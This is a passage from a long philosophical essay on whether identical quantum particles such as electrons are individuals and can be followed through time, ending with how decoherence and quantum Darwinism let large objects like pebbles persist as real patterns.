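Krause and his colleagues discuss this example and call the second reading a common misunderstanding. They think not even God could say which electron is at the South Pole. Dieks answers that it is the one at the South Pole, and that the question seems deep only to someone who has already labeled the electrons in some other way.

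The physics favors Dieks here, because a real measurement cannot depend on the labels. GianCarlo Ghirardi, Luca Marinatto and Tullio Weber showed in 2002 how to put questions about particles in a form that respects this. Let P(1) be 1 if label 1 goes with the South Pole and 0 if it does not, and define P(2) in the same way. "Is there at least one electron at the South Pole?" corresponds to

P(1) + P(2) − P(1)P(2).

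For the term S(1)N(2) this is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for N(1)S(2) it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The answer is therefore yes with certainty, and the same is true for the North Pole. The question "Is electron 1 at the South Pole?" corresponds to P(1) alone, which no instrument can measure. The interpretation that each electron is half at each pole depends entirely on such questions.

Experimenters talk as if they can single out particles. In the 1980s Hans Dehmelt's group kept one positron in a trap for three months, and he named it Priscilla. Krause regards this as a mock name, because any other positron in the trap would have left the physical situation the same. But that argument would not show that a sphere in Black's universe isn't an individual. Replacing the sphere with a perfect duplicate would also change nothing observable, and there would still be a particular sphere in that place. Krause has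 since called his approach and Dieks's complementary. He considers Dieks's useful for all physical purposes and his own more logically accurate.

The alternative view has a serious difficulty of its own: the particles it finds in a state are not unique. Define two new states that are each spread over both poles, A = (S + N)/√2 and B = (S − N)/√2. Multiplying out gives

[A(1)B(2) − B(1)A(2)] / √2 = −Ψ.

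The minus sign has no observable effect, so this is the same physical state as before. The reasoning that led us to say there is an electron at each pole also implies that there is one electron in state A and one in state B, neither of which is at either pole. The same is true of infinitely many other pairs of states. Dieks and Lubberdink suggest that position has a special status, perhaps because most interactions with the surroundings depend on it. This is plausible for electrons at opposite poles, but it helps less with the two electrons in a helium atom, which occupy the same region and differ only in spin. Their spin state has the same form whichever direction we choose as up, so we can equally say that one points up and one down, or that one points left and one right. Bigaj responds by making the existence of particles relative to a way of picking them out, which is a lot to accept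 in order to keep them distinguishable.

Sometimes the properties don't come together in complete sets. Compare two states of a pair of electrons at the poles with opposite spins:

- [S↑(1)N↓(2) − N↓(1)S↑(2)] / √2
- [S(1)N(2) + N(1)S(2)] [↑(1)↓(2) − ↓(1)↑(2)] / 2

The upper state contains an electron at the South Pole with spin up and another at the North Pole with spin down. In the lower state there is still something at each pole, but neither has a spin of its own. Physicists use states like this to show that quantum correlations violate Bell's inequality, and so cannot be explained by properties each particle carries with it. Bosons can also share exactly the same state, as very many atoms do in the cold cloud called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Dieks regards the condensate as one object rather than many atoms. He and Lubberdink conclude that particles are not fundamental. They think the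 concept of a particle applies only in favorable conditions, especially where decoherence has suppressed quantum effects, and that particles are ordinary individuals in those conditions.

### Whether there are particles at all

De Ronde and Klarreich object that Krause and Dieks both assume quantum theory is about small particles, and then argue about what sort of particles these are. De Ronde and Klarreich trace this assumption to Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac. They read Schrödinger's remark about sameness as a reason to drop the concept of a particle, not as the discovery of particles that lack identity. Schrödinger did complain that physicists had inherited the concept from earlier theory and that it prompted meaningless questions.

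This is persuasive as history but overstated as a criticism of Dieks, who already denies that particles are fundamental. De Ronde and Klarreich propose replacing particles with "powers of action", each with an intensity between 0 and 1. A quantum individual is then a set of powers from which one can calculate the intensities of all the others up to a given level of complexity. Whether such a set is an individual is at least as debatable as whether an electron is.

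Quantum field theory gives a better-established reason to doubt that particles are basic. The theory has one electron field for the whole universe. A field can vibrate in many patterns, called modes, and the energy of each mode changes only in steps. When there are three photons in a mode of the electromagnetic field, the mode is three steps above its lowest level. A mode of the electron field can only be empty or occupied. The electron's mass and charge appear in the equation for the field, so they are the same for every electron. This explains why electrons are exactly alike, which a theory of separate particles has to assume.

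It also makes Schrödinger's bank account a closer analogy. Someone who asks which of the three steps is the first photon has misunderstood what is being counted. The number of photons can also be indefinite. In ideal laser light with an average of four photons, the chance of finding exactly four is about 20 percent, and of finding none about 2 percent. Before the measurement, the light has no definite number of photons, just as an electron may have no definite position. Conservation of charge prevents a state from being indefinite between one electron and two, but the number of electron–positron pairs can be indefinite.

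Some quantum states have no definite particle number, which is awkward for a theory in which every collection has a quasi-cardinal. *A formal framework for the study of the notion of undefined particle number in quantum mechanics* (2013) tries to extend the mathematics of collections to cover these states. Such states largely undermine the intuition that non-individuals can at least be counted.

Relativity causes trouble for location as well. In 1996 the philosopher David Malament proved a theorem about particles that have a position. He assumed that

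- a particle is never found in two separate regions at once;
- a measurement in one region does not affect the statistics in a distant region at the same time;
- the particle's energy has a lower limit; and
- the laws are the same at all places and times.

It follows that the probability of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero. Something that could never be found anywhere is not a particle, so at least one of the assumptions must be given up, and physicists are reluctant to give up any except the assumption that there are localized particles. In 2002, Hans Halvorson and Rob Clifton extended the result to particles with only a fuzzy location, and showed that field theory has no quantity that strictly counts the particles in a bounded region. They also explained that detectors still seem to register particles in definite places because some quantities in the theory are close enough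 to a local count for all practical purposes.

An electron "at the South Pole" is therefore an approximation, though an excellent one. Dieks can accept this easily, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks Schrödinger's non-individuals are the ultimate constituents of matter. The field may not be a lasting thing in the ordinary sense either. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a kind of stuff that fills space or only a pattern of properties of spacetime regions.

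### A choice that physics leaves open

French and Bas van Fraassen argue that physics underdetermines whether particles are individuals. Quantum mechanics is compatible both with individuals whose joint states are always symmetric or antisymmetric and with non-individuals, and no experiment could favor one view over the other.

Redhead and Paul Teller tried to break the tie by arguing against labels. If electrons have labels, the mathematics contains states that never occur, such as S(1)N(2) on its own. A theory without labels has no such states, so their absence needs no explanation. Teller compared the problem to a cold cup of tea, which never starts to boil by itself. Statistical mechanics explains why, and he thought a theory of labelled electrons should likewise explain why some of its states never occur. A defender of individuals can reply that the explanation for the tea relies on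 special conditions in the early universe. Initial conditions could also explain the missing electron states, because electrons that began in an antisymmetric state would still be in one. French made a similar argument for bosons.

This defense works, but it preserves labels that serve no other purpose. As Jeremy Butterfield has argued, the labels are even harder to maintain in field theory, where the number of particles can be indefinite, though van Fraassen thinks a labelled version is possible there too. Dropping the labels is simpler, and it doesn't require accepting non-individuals, since Dieks drops them and still finds ordinary individuals wherever particles are well separated.

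Claim (b), that indistinguishability shows that matter has no identity, is therefore too strong. Physicists can make all their predictions without giving electrons any identity beyond their properties. Whether electrons have such an identity anyway, or have one through their properties, depends on philosophical assumptions that the experiments do not test.

Structural realists such as Steven French and James Ladyman argue that if our best physics cannot settle whether electrons are individuals, we should stop treating objects as basic and be realists about structure, meaning the laws, symmetries and relations that physics describes. On this view, an electron is little more than a fixed combination of mass, charge and spin within that structure. Ernst Cassirer had a similar idea in 1937, when he described quantum objects as "points of intersection" of relations.

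Relations seem to need things to relate, so some structuralists hold only that objects and relations depend on each other. It is also unclear whether the underdetermination supports structuralism. Van Fraassen starts from the same premise but concludes that a physical theory describes only how the world could be, so we can accept quantum mechanics without believing in individuals, non-individuals or fundamental structure.

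## Whether an electron can be followed through time

Knowing that an electron is at the South Pole now does not settle whether it is the electron a detector registered there a second ago. Some philosophers think that an individual needs a history as well as a location. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Saunders calls something an individual only if one could identify it uniquely for as long as it lasts. Schrödinger denied that particles have any "sameness", including over time. In lectures he gave in Dublin in 1950, he said that calling a particle the same as a similar one observed nearby a moment earlier "has no absolute meaning" (quoted in Goyal, 2018, *Persistence and Nonpersistence as Complementary Models of Identical Quantum Particles*).

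Schrödinger denied that an electron persists through time, not just that it can be reidentified. The two claims are easy to confuse, because people normally believe that a thing has lasted when they have some way of checking that it is the same thing. Goyal examines how good those checks are in four cases.

### How the means of reidentification run out

In everyday life, we can usually identify something we have seen before by its appearance. You recognize a friend at the station without having watched her since you last met. Even coins from the same mint have different nicks under a microscope, and a biologist can glue tiny barcodes to ants to tell them apart. When appearance isn't enough, we can track the object, as a birdwatcher does when she keeps her eyes on one bird as the flock passes over.

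Classical point particles have no marks to identify them, and a snapshot of an electron and a proton would show only two similar dots. Mass and charge show up only in how a particle moves, for example in how sharply a magnetic field bends its path, so an experimenter has to follow a particle for a while to measure them. Classical physics allows this because particles move continuously and an ideal observer can look as often and as closely as she likes without disturbing them. Once she knows the masses and charges of two different particles, she can also let them collide out of sight and measure them afterward to tell which is which. If the particles are exactly alike, she has to watch the whole collision to keep track of them.

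In quantum theory, tracking particles during a collision changes the collision. For example, if an electron in a helium atom is located to within a tenth of the atom's width, the uncertainty principle implies that its kinetic energy will average at least 95 electronvolts, and 25 are enough to remove an electron from the atom. Experimenters therefore leave an interaction alone and measure only before and after it. They can still tell an electron from a proton by mass and charge, but two electrons have the same mass and charge, so neither tracking them nor comparing their properties shows which is which.

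| Case | Appearance | Tracking through an interaction | Mass and charge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday things | Usually enough | Possible | Rarely needed |
| Classical particles | No help | Possible in principle | Enough if the particles differ |
| Different quantum particles | No help | Would change the interaction | Enough |
| Identical quantum particles | No help | Would change the interaction | No help |

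Electrons are exactly alike and measurements disturb them, so there is no evidence that an electron persists through an interaction. Neither fact is enough alone, because an observer could track identical classical particles and could tell different quantum particles apart by their masses.

Electrons can sometimes be told apart. An electron in a trap in one laboratory will not change places with an electron in another. Goyal also notes that if two electrons start with opposite spins, and nothing in the collision affects spin, measuring the spins afterwards shows which is which. Interference also disappears in that case. The philosopher Tomasz Bigaj takes this as a sign that interference occurs exactly when the particles' identities are lost.

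Goyal (2026), in *Understanding Quantum Theory*, compares two colliding electrons with two airplanes that fly into a cloud and come out. Nobody saw the airplanes inside the cloud, but somebody could have followed them by radar, because radar waves push on an airplane far too weakly to matter. Any measurement precise enough to follow the electrons would replace the collision with a different one, so the belief that each electron lasted through the original collision loses what Goyal calls its "empirical cover".

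This is a reason to stop assuming that the electrons persist, but not evidence that they don't. People reasonably believe many things about the past that nobody can check any more. Goyal draws a cautious conclusion and recommends looking for an account of collisions that does not depend on persistence.

### Tracks in a bubble chamber

Any account of whether an electron can be followed through time has to allow for the many experiments in which physicists do follow electrons. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid that is hot enough to boil but has too few places for bubbles to start. A charged particle, such as an electron, leaves a trail of tiny bubbles as it crosses the tank. A photograph of the chamber shows separate bubbles, which physicists group into tracks, assuming that a single particle made all the bubbles in each track.

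They need this assumption to measure anything about the particle. In a magnetic field B, a particle with charge q and momentum p moves in a circle of radius

r = p/(qB).

In a magnetic field of one tesla, an electron with a momentum of 100 million electronvolts divided by the speed of light follows an arc with a radius of 33 centimeters. A physicist can learn about the electron from that radius only if one electron made the whole arc. Goyal (2023) points out in *Persistence and Reidentification in Systems of Identical Quantum Particles* that denying that electrons are ever reidentifiable undermines measurements on which quantum theory itself rests. Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara and Giuliano Toraldo di Francia had dismissed the sameness of a particle along its track as "mock persistence" because it lasts so briefly. The short duration seems irrelevant, since measuring the curvature requires the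 particle to persist only while it travels the arc.

An electron can be tracked in a bubble chamber because the bubbles locate it only roughly. For a bubble a hundredth of a millimeter across, the uncertainty principle requires a disturbance of only about one part in ten billion of the electron's momentum in the example. Collisions with the liquid's atoms disturb the electron more, but still leave a recognizable path. Schrödinger saw that tracks were a problem for his view, and allowed particles a "restricted identity" in such cases.

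Physicists treat electrons as separate systems when their wave functions don't overlap. If someone instead writes an antisymmetric state for two positrons in separate traps and takes label 1 to name one of them, that positron's average position will be halfway between the traps, where nobody ever finds a positron. Fitzpatrick (2016) shows in lecture notes on quantum mechanics why treating non-overlapping electrons separately is safe. Two electrons tend to be farther apart in some joint spin states and closer together in others, but the difference is substantial only where their wave functions overlap.

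No wave function ends abruptly, so strictly speaking the rule never applies. Textbooks often teach it only through examples, and they disagree about whether it follows from the symmetry of the joint state or is an extra assumption. To solve this, Goyal derives the treatment of identical particles from scratch, with isolation built in.

### Two models of the same flashes

He begins with detections instead of particles. Suppose detectors flash at places ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ at one time, and at m₁ and m₂ later. There are two ways to model what produced the flashes.

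In the persistence model, there are two lasting particles. Either the one at ℓ₁ went to m₁ and the other to m₂ (the direct transition, with amplitude α₁₂), or the one at ℓ₁ went to m₂ and the other to m₁ (the crossed transition, with amplitude α₂₁). In the nonpersistence model, a single object produced both flashes each time, so only one transition is possible, with amplitude α. Despite the model's name, the system as a whole still persists in it, but the model doesn't divide that system into two lasting parts.

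Physicists know how to calculate the direct and crossed amplitudes, but not how to calculate α on its own. Goyal therefore assumes that the first two determine the third through some unknown function H:

α = H(α₁₂, α₂₁).

Goyal (2013), in *Informational Approach to the Symmetrization Postulate*, works out what H must be. He first imposes an isolation condition. Suppose that one electron is in a hydrogen atom on Earth and another in a hydrogen atom on the Moon, and that they make certain transitions with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.5. The probabilities are 0.36 and 0.25, so the probability that both transitions happen is 0.09. The direct amplitude for the pair is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the crossed amplitude is zero. H(0.3, 0) must therefore have size 0.3, or the Moon would affect the result on Earth. In general,

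|H(z, 0)| = |z| and |H(0, z)| = |z|.

The remaining steps all use one requirement: if there are two valid ways to calculate an amplitude, they must agree.

1. Add a measurement between the first flashes and the last, with one detector too coarse to distinguish two neighboring places. Amplitudes for going through the two places add, and it must not matter whether one adds them before or after applying H. So H(a + a′, b + b′) = H(a, b) + H(a′, b′), which means that the direct and crossed amplitudes make separate contributions: H(a, b) = H(a, 0) + H(0, b).
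2. Amplitudes for successive stages multiply. If the particles go direct in one stage and cross in the next, a factor z must have the same effect in either stage, so H(z, 0)H(0, 1) = H(1, 0)H(0, z). The crossed contribution therefore has the same form as the direct one, apart from a constant factor k = H(0, 1)/H(1, 0).
3. A continuous function that respects both addition and multiplication of complex numbers, and is not always zero, either leaves them as they are or reverses the sign of their imaginary parts. The reversal has no effect on probabilities here, so H(a, b) can be taken as a + kb.
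4. By the isolation condition, k has size 1. If someone makes two measurements in immediate succession and then considers them in reverse order, the amplitude's imaginary part changes sign. H respects this only if k is a real number, so k is 1 or −1.

The result is

α = α₁₂ ± α₂₁,

with the plus sign for bosons and the minus sign for fermions. Goyal extends the argument to any number of particles.

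Goyal thinks the minus sign counts against the view that particles always persist. Feynman's standard rule is to add the amplitudes when a single particle can take either of two unobserved routes, and the same rule should seemingly apply to two persisting electrons with two possible transitions. Someone who believes that electrons persist can attribute the minus sign to the pair always having been in an antisymmetric state, but they have to assume that state, whereas Goyal derives the two possible signs.

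Goyal's assumption that α depends only on the total direct and crossed amplitudes is also substantive. An anyon's phase depends on how its path winds around the other anyons, and this information is not contained in the two totals. Goyal infers that identical particles confined to a plane are not, in general, anyons. The anyons in the Purdue experiment were collective excitations of many electrons, so they do not necessarily refute him, but they show that his rule does not cover everything that behaves like a particle.

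The derivation also gives the labels in a joint state a new meaning. For two particles on a line, it yields

ψ_ID(x₁, x₂) = ψ(x₁, x₂) ± ψ(x₂, x₁), with x₁ ≤ x₂.

On the right-hand side, x₁ and x₂ belong to the persistence model, in which 1 and 2 name particles. On the left-hand side, x₁ is the position of the leftmost flash. If the particles are isolated, one on the left and one on the right, the last term vanishes and the leftmost flash always comes from particle 1. The no-overlap rule then follows from the formula.

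Goyal compares the two models to Niels Bohr's account of waves and particles, in which physicists need both pictures even though they contradict each other. But every calculation uses the persistence model, and no numbers come from the other model's single lasting object. A skeptic could therefore accept the formula for α and still doubt that the object exists.

### Losing identity by degrees

Two electrons in a bubble chamber may pass so close that the crossed amplitude is no longer negligible. Goyal says that they then keep their identity over time only partially, to an extent that depends on the two amplitudes. The table shows this for a direct amplitude of 0.3 and several crossed amplitudes, all with the same phase. The second column gives the probability that the particles swapped, calculated as if they were of different kinds.

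| Crossed amplitude | Chance of a swap | Probability of the flashes, different particles | Probability of the flashes, electrons with matching spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 1% | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0001% | 0.0900 | 0.0898 |

With a crossed amplitude of 0.0003, a physicist can safely say that each electron kept to its own track, but at 0.1 that description is a rough approximation. Lost identity can be measured by the chance of a swap or by the effect of interference, and anyone who wants to say how much identity is left has to choose between them because they shrink at different rates. The chance of a swap is the square of the crossed amplitude, while interference depends on the amplitude itself. At 0.1, the chance of a swap is only 1 percent, but interference still lowers the probability of the flashes by a fifth.

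For electrons in atoms, the overlap of their states gives an idea of how isolated they are. If two hydrogen atoms are in their lowest level at a distance R, the overlap is

S = e^(−R/a) (1 + R/a + R²/3a²),

where a is 0.053 nanometers, the typical distance of the electron from the nucleus. At 0.074 nanometers, the distance between the nuclei in a hydrogen molecule, S is about 0.75. At one nanometer it is about one in a million. For atoms a meter apart it is of order exp(−2 × 10¹⁰), a decimal point followed by more than eight billion zeros before the first other digit. No conceivable experiment could detect an effect that small.

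The electrons in two atoms a meter apart are as easy to tell apart as two stones, but only for as long as the atoms have been separate. If the atoms were part of one molecule yesterday, their separation today does not establish that either electron is the same as a particular electron from before the molecule formed.

### Lowe's electron

Identity over time seems to disappear completely in a case described by the philosopher E. J. Lowe, in which a helium ion captures an electron, a, and later releases an electron, b. Lowe concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether a is b.

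Goyal agrees. Before the capture, electron a is isolated from the ion's electron, so the persistence model is sufficient and the name "a" refers to a particular electron. After the release, the same is true of "b". But inside the atom the electrons' states overlap heavily, and physicists cannot explain the atom's behavior by supposing that electron a left and the other stayed, or the reverse. The case is clearest if the two electrons' spins match, because if they were opposite and undisturbed, the released electron's spin would show which one it was.

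In *Particles, Statistics and Identity in Quantum Theory*, Dieks rejects the received view that particles of one kind lack identity. On his approach, we can distinguish the free electron from the ion's electron by their states before the capture, and again after the release. But the approach does not determine which of the later electrons is which of the earlier ones.

Goyal proposes that the electrons in a helium atom are potential parts, an idea from an old doctrine about parts and wholes. Suppose a baker cuts a lump of dough in two. On the doctrine of actual parts, the two pieces already existed and the knife only separated them. On the doctrine of potential parts, the lump could be divided this way, but the pieces did not exist as individual things until the cut. On this view, stripping both electrons from the helium nucleus makes them actual, and the single object of the nonpersistence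 model then ceases to exist. A hydrogen atom does not need this treatment because its electron and proton are different kinds of particle.

The analogy is imperfect, because the baker could have cut the dough into three pieces instead, whereas a helium atom always yields exactly two electrons. The atom therefore already has a definite number of potential electrons, which makes them seem more actual than pieces of uncut dough.

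This doctrine is also in tension with Lowe's conclusion. If releasing b brings it into existence as an individual, it is natural to say that b is a new electron and therefore not a. Evans and Salmon's argument against indeterminate identity leads to the same answer. To keep Lowe's conclusion, Goyal would have to reject that argument and allow that an electron can stop being an actual thing and perhaps become one again, as a watch might when someone takes it apart and reassembles it.

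Bigaj's proposal avoids this difficulty by using a relation weaker than identity. When two electrons enter a collision and two leave it, the pair is the same throughout, but neither outgoing electron is identical with either incoming one. Instead, a relation Bigaj calls partial genidentity, after Lewin's term for the relation between the stages of a lasting thing, links each outgoing electron to both incoming ones. Because this relation is not identity, one electron can have it to two others, and it can come in degrees without violating Leibniz's Law. The pair could not keep its identity when neither member does if it were nothing more than its two members, so Bigaj's account, like Goyal's, gives the whole system a more secure identity than its parts.

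### Electrons with continuous paths

There is a version of quantum theory in which Lowe's question always has an answer. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, every electron has an exact position at all times, and the wave function guides its motion. Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Are All Particles Identical?*, give the law for the position Qᵢ of particle i:

dQᵢ/dt = (ħ/mᵢ) Im(ψ*∇ᵢψ) / (ψ*ψ).

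Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and mᵢ is the particle's mass. For particles without spin, the formula makes velocity depend on how quickly the amplitude's arrow turns from one point to the next. Each particle always has a continuous path, so one of the electrons that entered the helium atom is the one that came out, although nobody can discover which.

Interference is the best evidence that there is no fact about which electron is which after a collision. If the electrons had taken either the direct or the crossed route, one would expect the probabilities of the two to add, and they don't. But this reasoning assumes that nothing travels along the route the electrons didn't take. In Bohmian mechanics, an electron that meets a screen with two slits goes through one, but its wave goes through both and then guides the electron toward some places and away from others. Likewise, in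 a collision, the crossed amplitude is part of the wave, so it can affect the result even if the electrons did not cross.

The theory can settle whether two particles bounced off or passed through each other. Suppose two electrons with matching spins approach along a line. The theory's law of motion treats them alike, so if they reached the same point, they would have the same velocity there. Since the law allows an arrangement of particles only one past and one future, electrons that met would always have been together. These two start apart, so they never meet and cannot pass. Their waves can go through each other, but the electrons turn back, and each leaves with the wave that brought the other.

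In Bohmian mechanics, following an electron through time does not require a label or a haecceity. *Bohmian Mechanics* (2009) explains that an arrangement of identical particles is just a set of points in space, so exchanging two of them does not change the arrangement. The particles' continuous paths still determine "who is who" at different times. So even if permuting electrons at one moment changes nothing, there may still be a fact about which electron is which later on.

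Whenever standard quantum mechanics makes unambiguous predictions, Bohmian mechanics makes the same ones, so experiments can neither reveal the paths it assigns to particles nor rule them out. Goldstein and colleagues show that the set of paths isn't unique by comparing the usual version of the theory with one in which all particles are fundamentally of one kind. In the second version, a particle is only a point, and it behaves like an electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) depending on which part of the wave function guides it. They derive this version's law of motion by averaging the flow and density of probability over all permutations of the particles.

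Suppose that an electron and a muon approach each other along a line without interacting. Under the usual law of motion, they pass through each other. Under a second law, which treats both particles alike, they turn back, and the particle that arrived as an electron leaves as a muon. Goldstein and colleagues argue that no experiment could distinguish the two laws, because experimenters read every result from the positions of particles, such as those in a pointer, and both laws give these positions the same probabilities.

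Critics can fairly object that Bohmian mechanics posits facts that no evidence could favor over their rivals. Goldstein and colleagues reply that simplicity and naturalness might still favor one version. The theory also implies that a particle's velocity can depend instantly on the positions of distant particles, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. These are reasons to prefer another interpretation, but they do not make the idea of a lasting electron incoherent. Schrödinger's claim that "the same electron" has no absolute meaning, and with it claim (b), therefore depends on which interpretation of quantum theory is correct.

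Interpretations without paths generally support Schrödinger's view. In spontaneous-collapse theories, the wave function localizes at random. In the best-known version, this happens to a given electron only about once in several hundred million years, but almost immediately to some particle in a large object. Collapses can explain why a track consists of bubbles in definite places, but an electron inside a helium atom has no definite position between collapses, so its history is still missing. John Bell suggested treating the collapse events themselves as the basic constituents of matter, which is close to Goyal's idea of starting from flashes.

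In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, and each possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Within a branch, decoherence makes it a good approximation to say that one electron made a given track. But an electron may have successors in many branches after a measurement. If these successors are distinct, the original electron cannot be identical to all of them, because identity is transitive. One could reply that several electrons shared a history before the branches separated, but then even an isolated electron in a trap may be more than one.

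## How lasting objects arise from matter

A pebble contains about 10²⁴ electrons, many of which are no easier to follow than the two in Lowe's helium atom. Yet anyone can follow the pebble, because tracking a whole does not require tracking its parts. If two of its electrons exchange roles, the pebble keeps its shape, weight and position. The no-overlap rule lets physicists treat each pebble as a separate system because its electrons, taken together, stay apart from those of other pebbles.

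Large objects also differ from one another in ways that electrons cannot. Two flawless one-milligram diamonds with the same shape and number of atoms would still almost certainly differ in how their isotopes are arranged. About 1.1 percent of natural carbon atoms are carbon-13, scattered at random through the crystal, and nearly all the rest are carbon-12. The probability that atoms at corresponding places in the two diamonds are the same isotope is 0.989² + 0.011² ≈ 0.978. Each diamond has 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, so the chance that every pair matches is 0.978 raised to that power, which is a decimal point followed by almost 500 quadrillion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

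Even perfect duplicates would differ in what affects them. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule. Two identical objects on such a grid contain the same information, but if they cannot interact, changing one affects its future and not the other's.

### Why large objects stay in one place

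Quantum theory allows a pebble to be in a superposition of two places, or spread along the whole beach, but decoherence prevents this. In such a superposition, the pebble's state would overlap with those of other pebbles, and nobody could track it.

Suppose a dust grain is in a superposition of two positions, X₁ and X₂, when a photon bounces off it. The photon ends up in state A if the grain is at X₁ and in state B if it is at X₂, so the joint state is

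[X₁A + X₂B] / √2.

The photon now acts like the tags in the beam-splitter experiments. Any interference between the grain's two positions is multiplied by the overlap of A and B. This overlap may be 0.999 for one photon, but ten thousand such photons multiply the interference by 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 0.0001.

The speed of this process depends on how the distance Δx between the two positions compares with the wavelength of whatever hits the grain. If the wavelength is much longer, each hit reveals little about the position, and the decoherence time is

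τ = 1 / (Λ Δx²),

where Λ depends on the grain and its surroundings. Doubling the distance makes decoherence four times as fast. If the wavelength is much shorter than Δx, one hit is enough, so τ is simply the average time between hits.

Tegmark (1993), in *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering*, gives figures for a grain about 10 micrometers across. In ordinary air, 10²⁴ molecules cross each square centimeter every second, so 10¹⁸ hit the grain's area of about 10⁻⁶ square centimeters. Their wavelength is smaller than an atom. If the grain's two positions are 10 micrometers apart, its decoherence time is therefore about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross an atom.

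Even in the emptiest regions of space, microwave radiation left over from the early universe would hit the grain. The radiation's wavelength is about two millimeters, so the long-wavelength formula applies. With Λ at 5 × 10⁵ per square centimeter per second and Δx² at 10⁻⁶ square centimeters, τ is two seconds.

| What hits the grain | What one hit reveals | Decoherence time |
|---|---|---|
| Air molecules | Which position it is in | 10⁻¹⁸ seconds |
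| Sunlight | Which position it is in | 10⁻¹¹ seconds |
| Molecules left in a laboratory vacuum | Which position it is in | 10⁻⁵ seconds |
| Cosmic microwave background | Almost nothing | 2 seconds |

The review *Quantum Decoherence* (2019) lists a much shorter decoherence time for dust in air, 10⁻³¹ seconds. That figure comes from applying the long-wavelength formula to air molecules, although the review also explains that the decoherence rate can't exceed the collision rate.

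A free particle's wave function spreads out over time, while collisions keep narrowing it. Tegmark calculates where the two effects balance. In air, a dust grain's wave function ends up at most 10⁻¹⁷ meters wide, about a hundredth of the width of a proton. A free electron's wave function can be a micrometer wide, ten thousand times the width of an atom.

A pebble stays in one place because nobody can isolate it well enough from its surroundings, not simply because it is large. Experimenters have made fullerenes, which are large carbon molecules, interfere with themselves, and the interference faded at the predicted rate as they let in gas. *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) calculates that scattered laser light would not prevent interference after a millisecond, even for particles heavier than 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, which contain more than ten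 billion atoms.

Decoherence does not explain why someone who looks for the grain finds it in one of the two positions rather than the other. Collapse theories, Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation explain this in different ways. But they all have to account for the loss of interference, and once interference is lost, one can treat the grain as having a position and a path.

### Records in the surroundings

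The physicist Wojciech Zurek calls the states that survive this process pointer states, after the pointer on a measuring instrument. Interactions with the surroundings mostly depend on where things are, so they leave a state with a definite location nearly unchanged, but not a superposition of distant locations. Physicists can find a system's pointer states by ranking its possible states by how predictable they remain. In standard models, the most predictable states are narrow wave packets whose position and momentum are both as definite as the uncertainty principle allows.

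The photons that cause decoherence also carry away information about the grain's location. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, argues that only pointer states can leave many such records, and calls the process quantum Darwinism because these states survive and their records multiply. Two people can see the same pebble by different photons and agree about where it is without disturbing it.

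Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculate how many records of its location a grain one micrometer across leaves in the sunlight it scatters. After a millionth of a second, the scattered photons hold about 100 million such records. The number grows steadily, by about one record every two decoherence times if each record must hold 90 percent of the information. Light that came equally from all directions, which real light almost never does, would still cause decoherence but would leave no readable records, because the photons' directions would already be completely random.

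Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, tested the idea on a chip. In one experiment, two qubits represented the object and ten represented the photons around it. As they included more of the ten, the object's possible states clustered more tightly around its two pointer states.

A second experiment used one qubit as the object, four as its surroundings and four more that could disturb the records. When the last four were set not to disturb the records, a single qubit from the surroundings contained about one bit of information about the object, which is all there was to learn about its pointer state. A second and third qubit added no information, but all four together gave 1.83 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of two. The extra information is in quantum correlations that can be detected only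 with access to the entire surroundings. For an everyday object such as a pebble, that would require collecting every photon that has bounced off it, which nobody can do.

The experimenters chose the interactions on the chip, so their result confirms that the mechanism works but does not show how common it is. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) shows that records can also form by way of a measuring apparatus, so direct contact may not be necessary.

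These records connect the positions of the pebble as a whole into a single path, whether or not anyone looks. That path is enough to identify the pebble on the windowsill as the one from the beach, even though the records do not identify its individual electrons.

### What makes a pattern real

If a pebble is only a pattern in matter that lacks lasting parts, one may wonder whether it really exists. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item and that someone could use to make predictions.

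His main example was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is on or off. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. To find where it will be after 400 steps, one could update every cell on a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, which takes 16 million updates. Or one could divide 400 by four to find that it will have moved 100 cells, provided nothing gets in its way. The second method works even though no cell ever moves. A cat similarly keeps its form and habits while food and breath replace its atoms.

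Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, applies what he calls Dennett's criterion to physics. On this criterion, a large object is a pattern, and whether it is real depends on how much theories that include it help to explain and predict. A zoologist who described a jungle only atom by atom could not see why deer run from a tiger, so Wallace counts the tiger as objectively real.

James Ladyman and Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They hold that to exist is to be a real pattern. A real pattern must allow predictions that no simpler pattern provides. This applies to electrons as much as to tigers, so on their view a pebble is as real as its particles.

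A weakness of the test is that a pattern's usefulness depends on how much error one tolerates. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) illustrates this with pictures of a checkerboard in which more and more of the small squares have the wrong color. Someone who wants a rough prediction will use the checkerboard pattern, but a theory that allows no error must list the squares one by one. The paper concludes that a fundamental theory would not include such patterns. That seems right, but the regularity is still in the picture even when someone lists every square. One can also treat usefulness as evidence that a pattern exists, rather than as what makes it exist. The deer's tiger would then be real even if no deer or zoologist found the concept useful.

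### Measuring individuality

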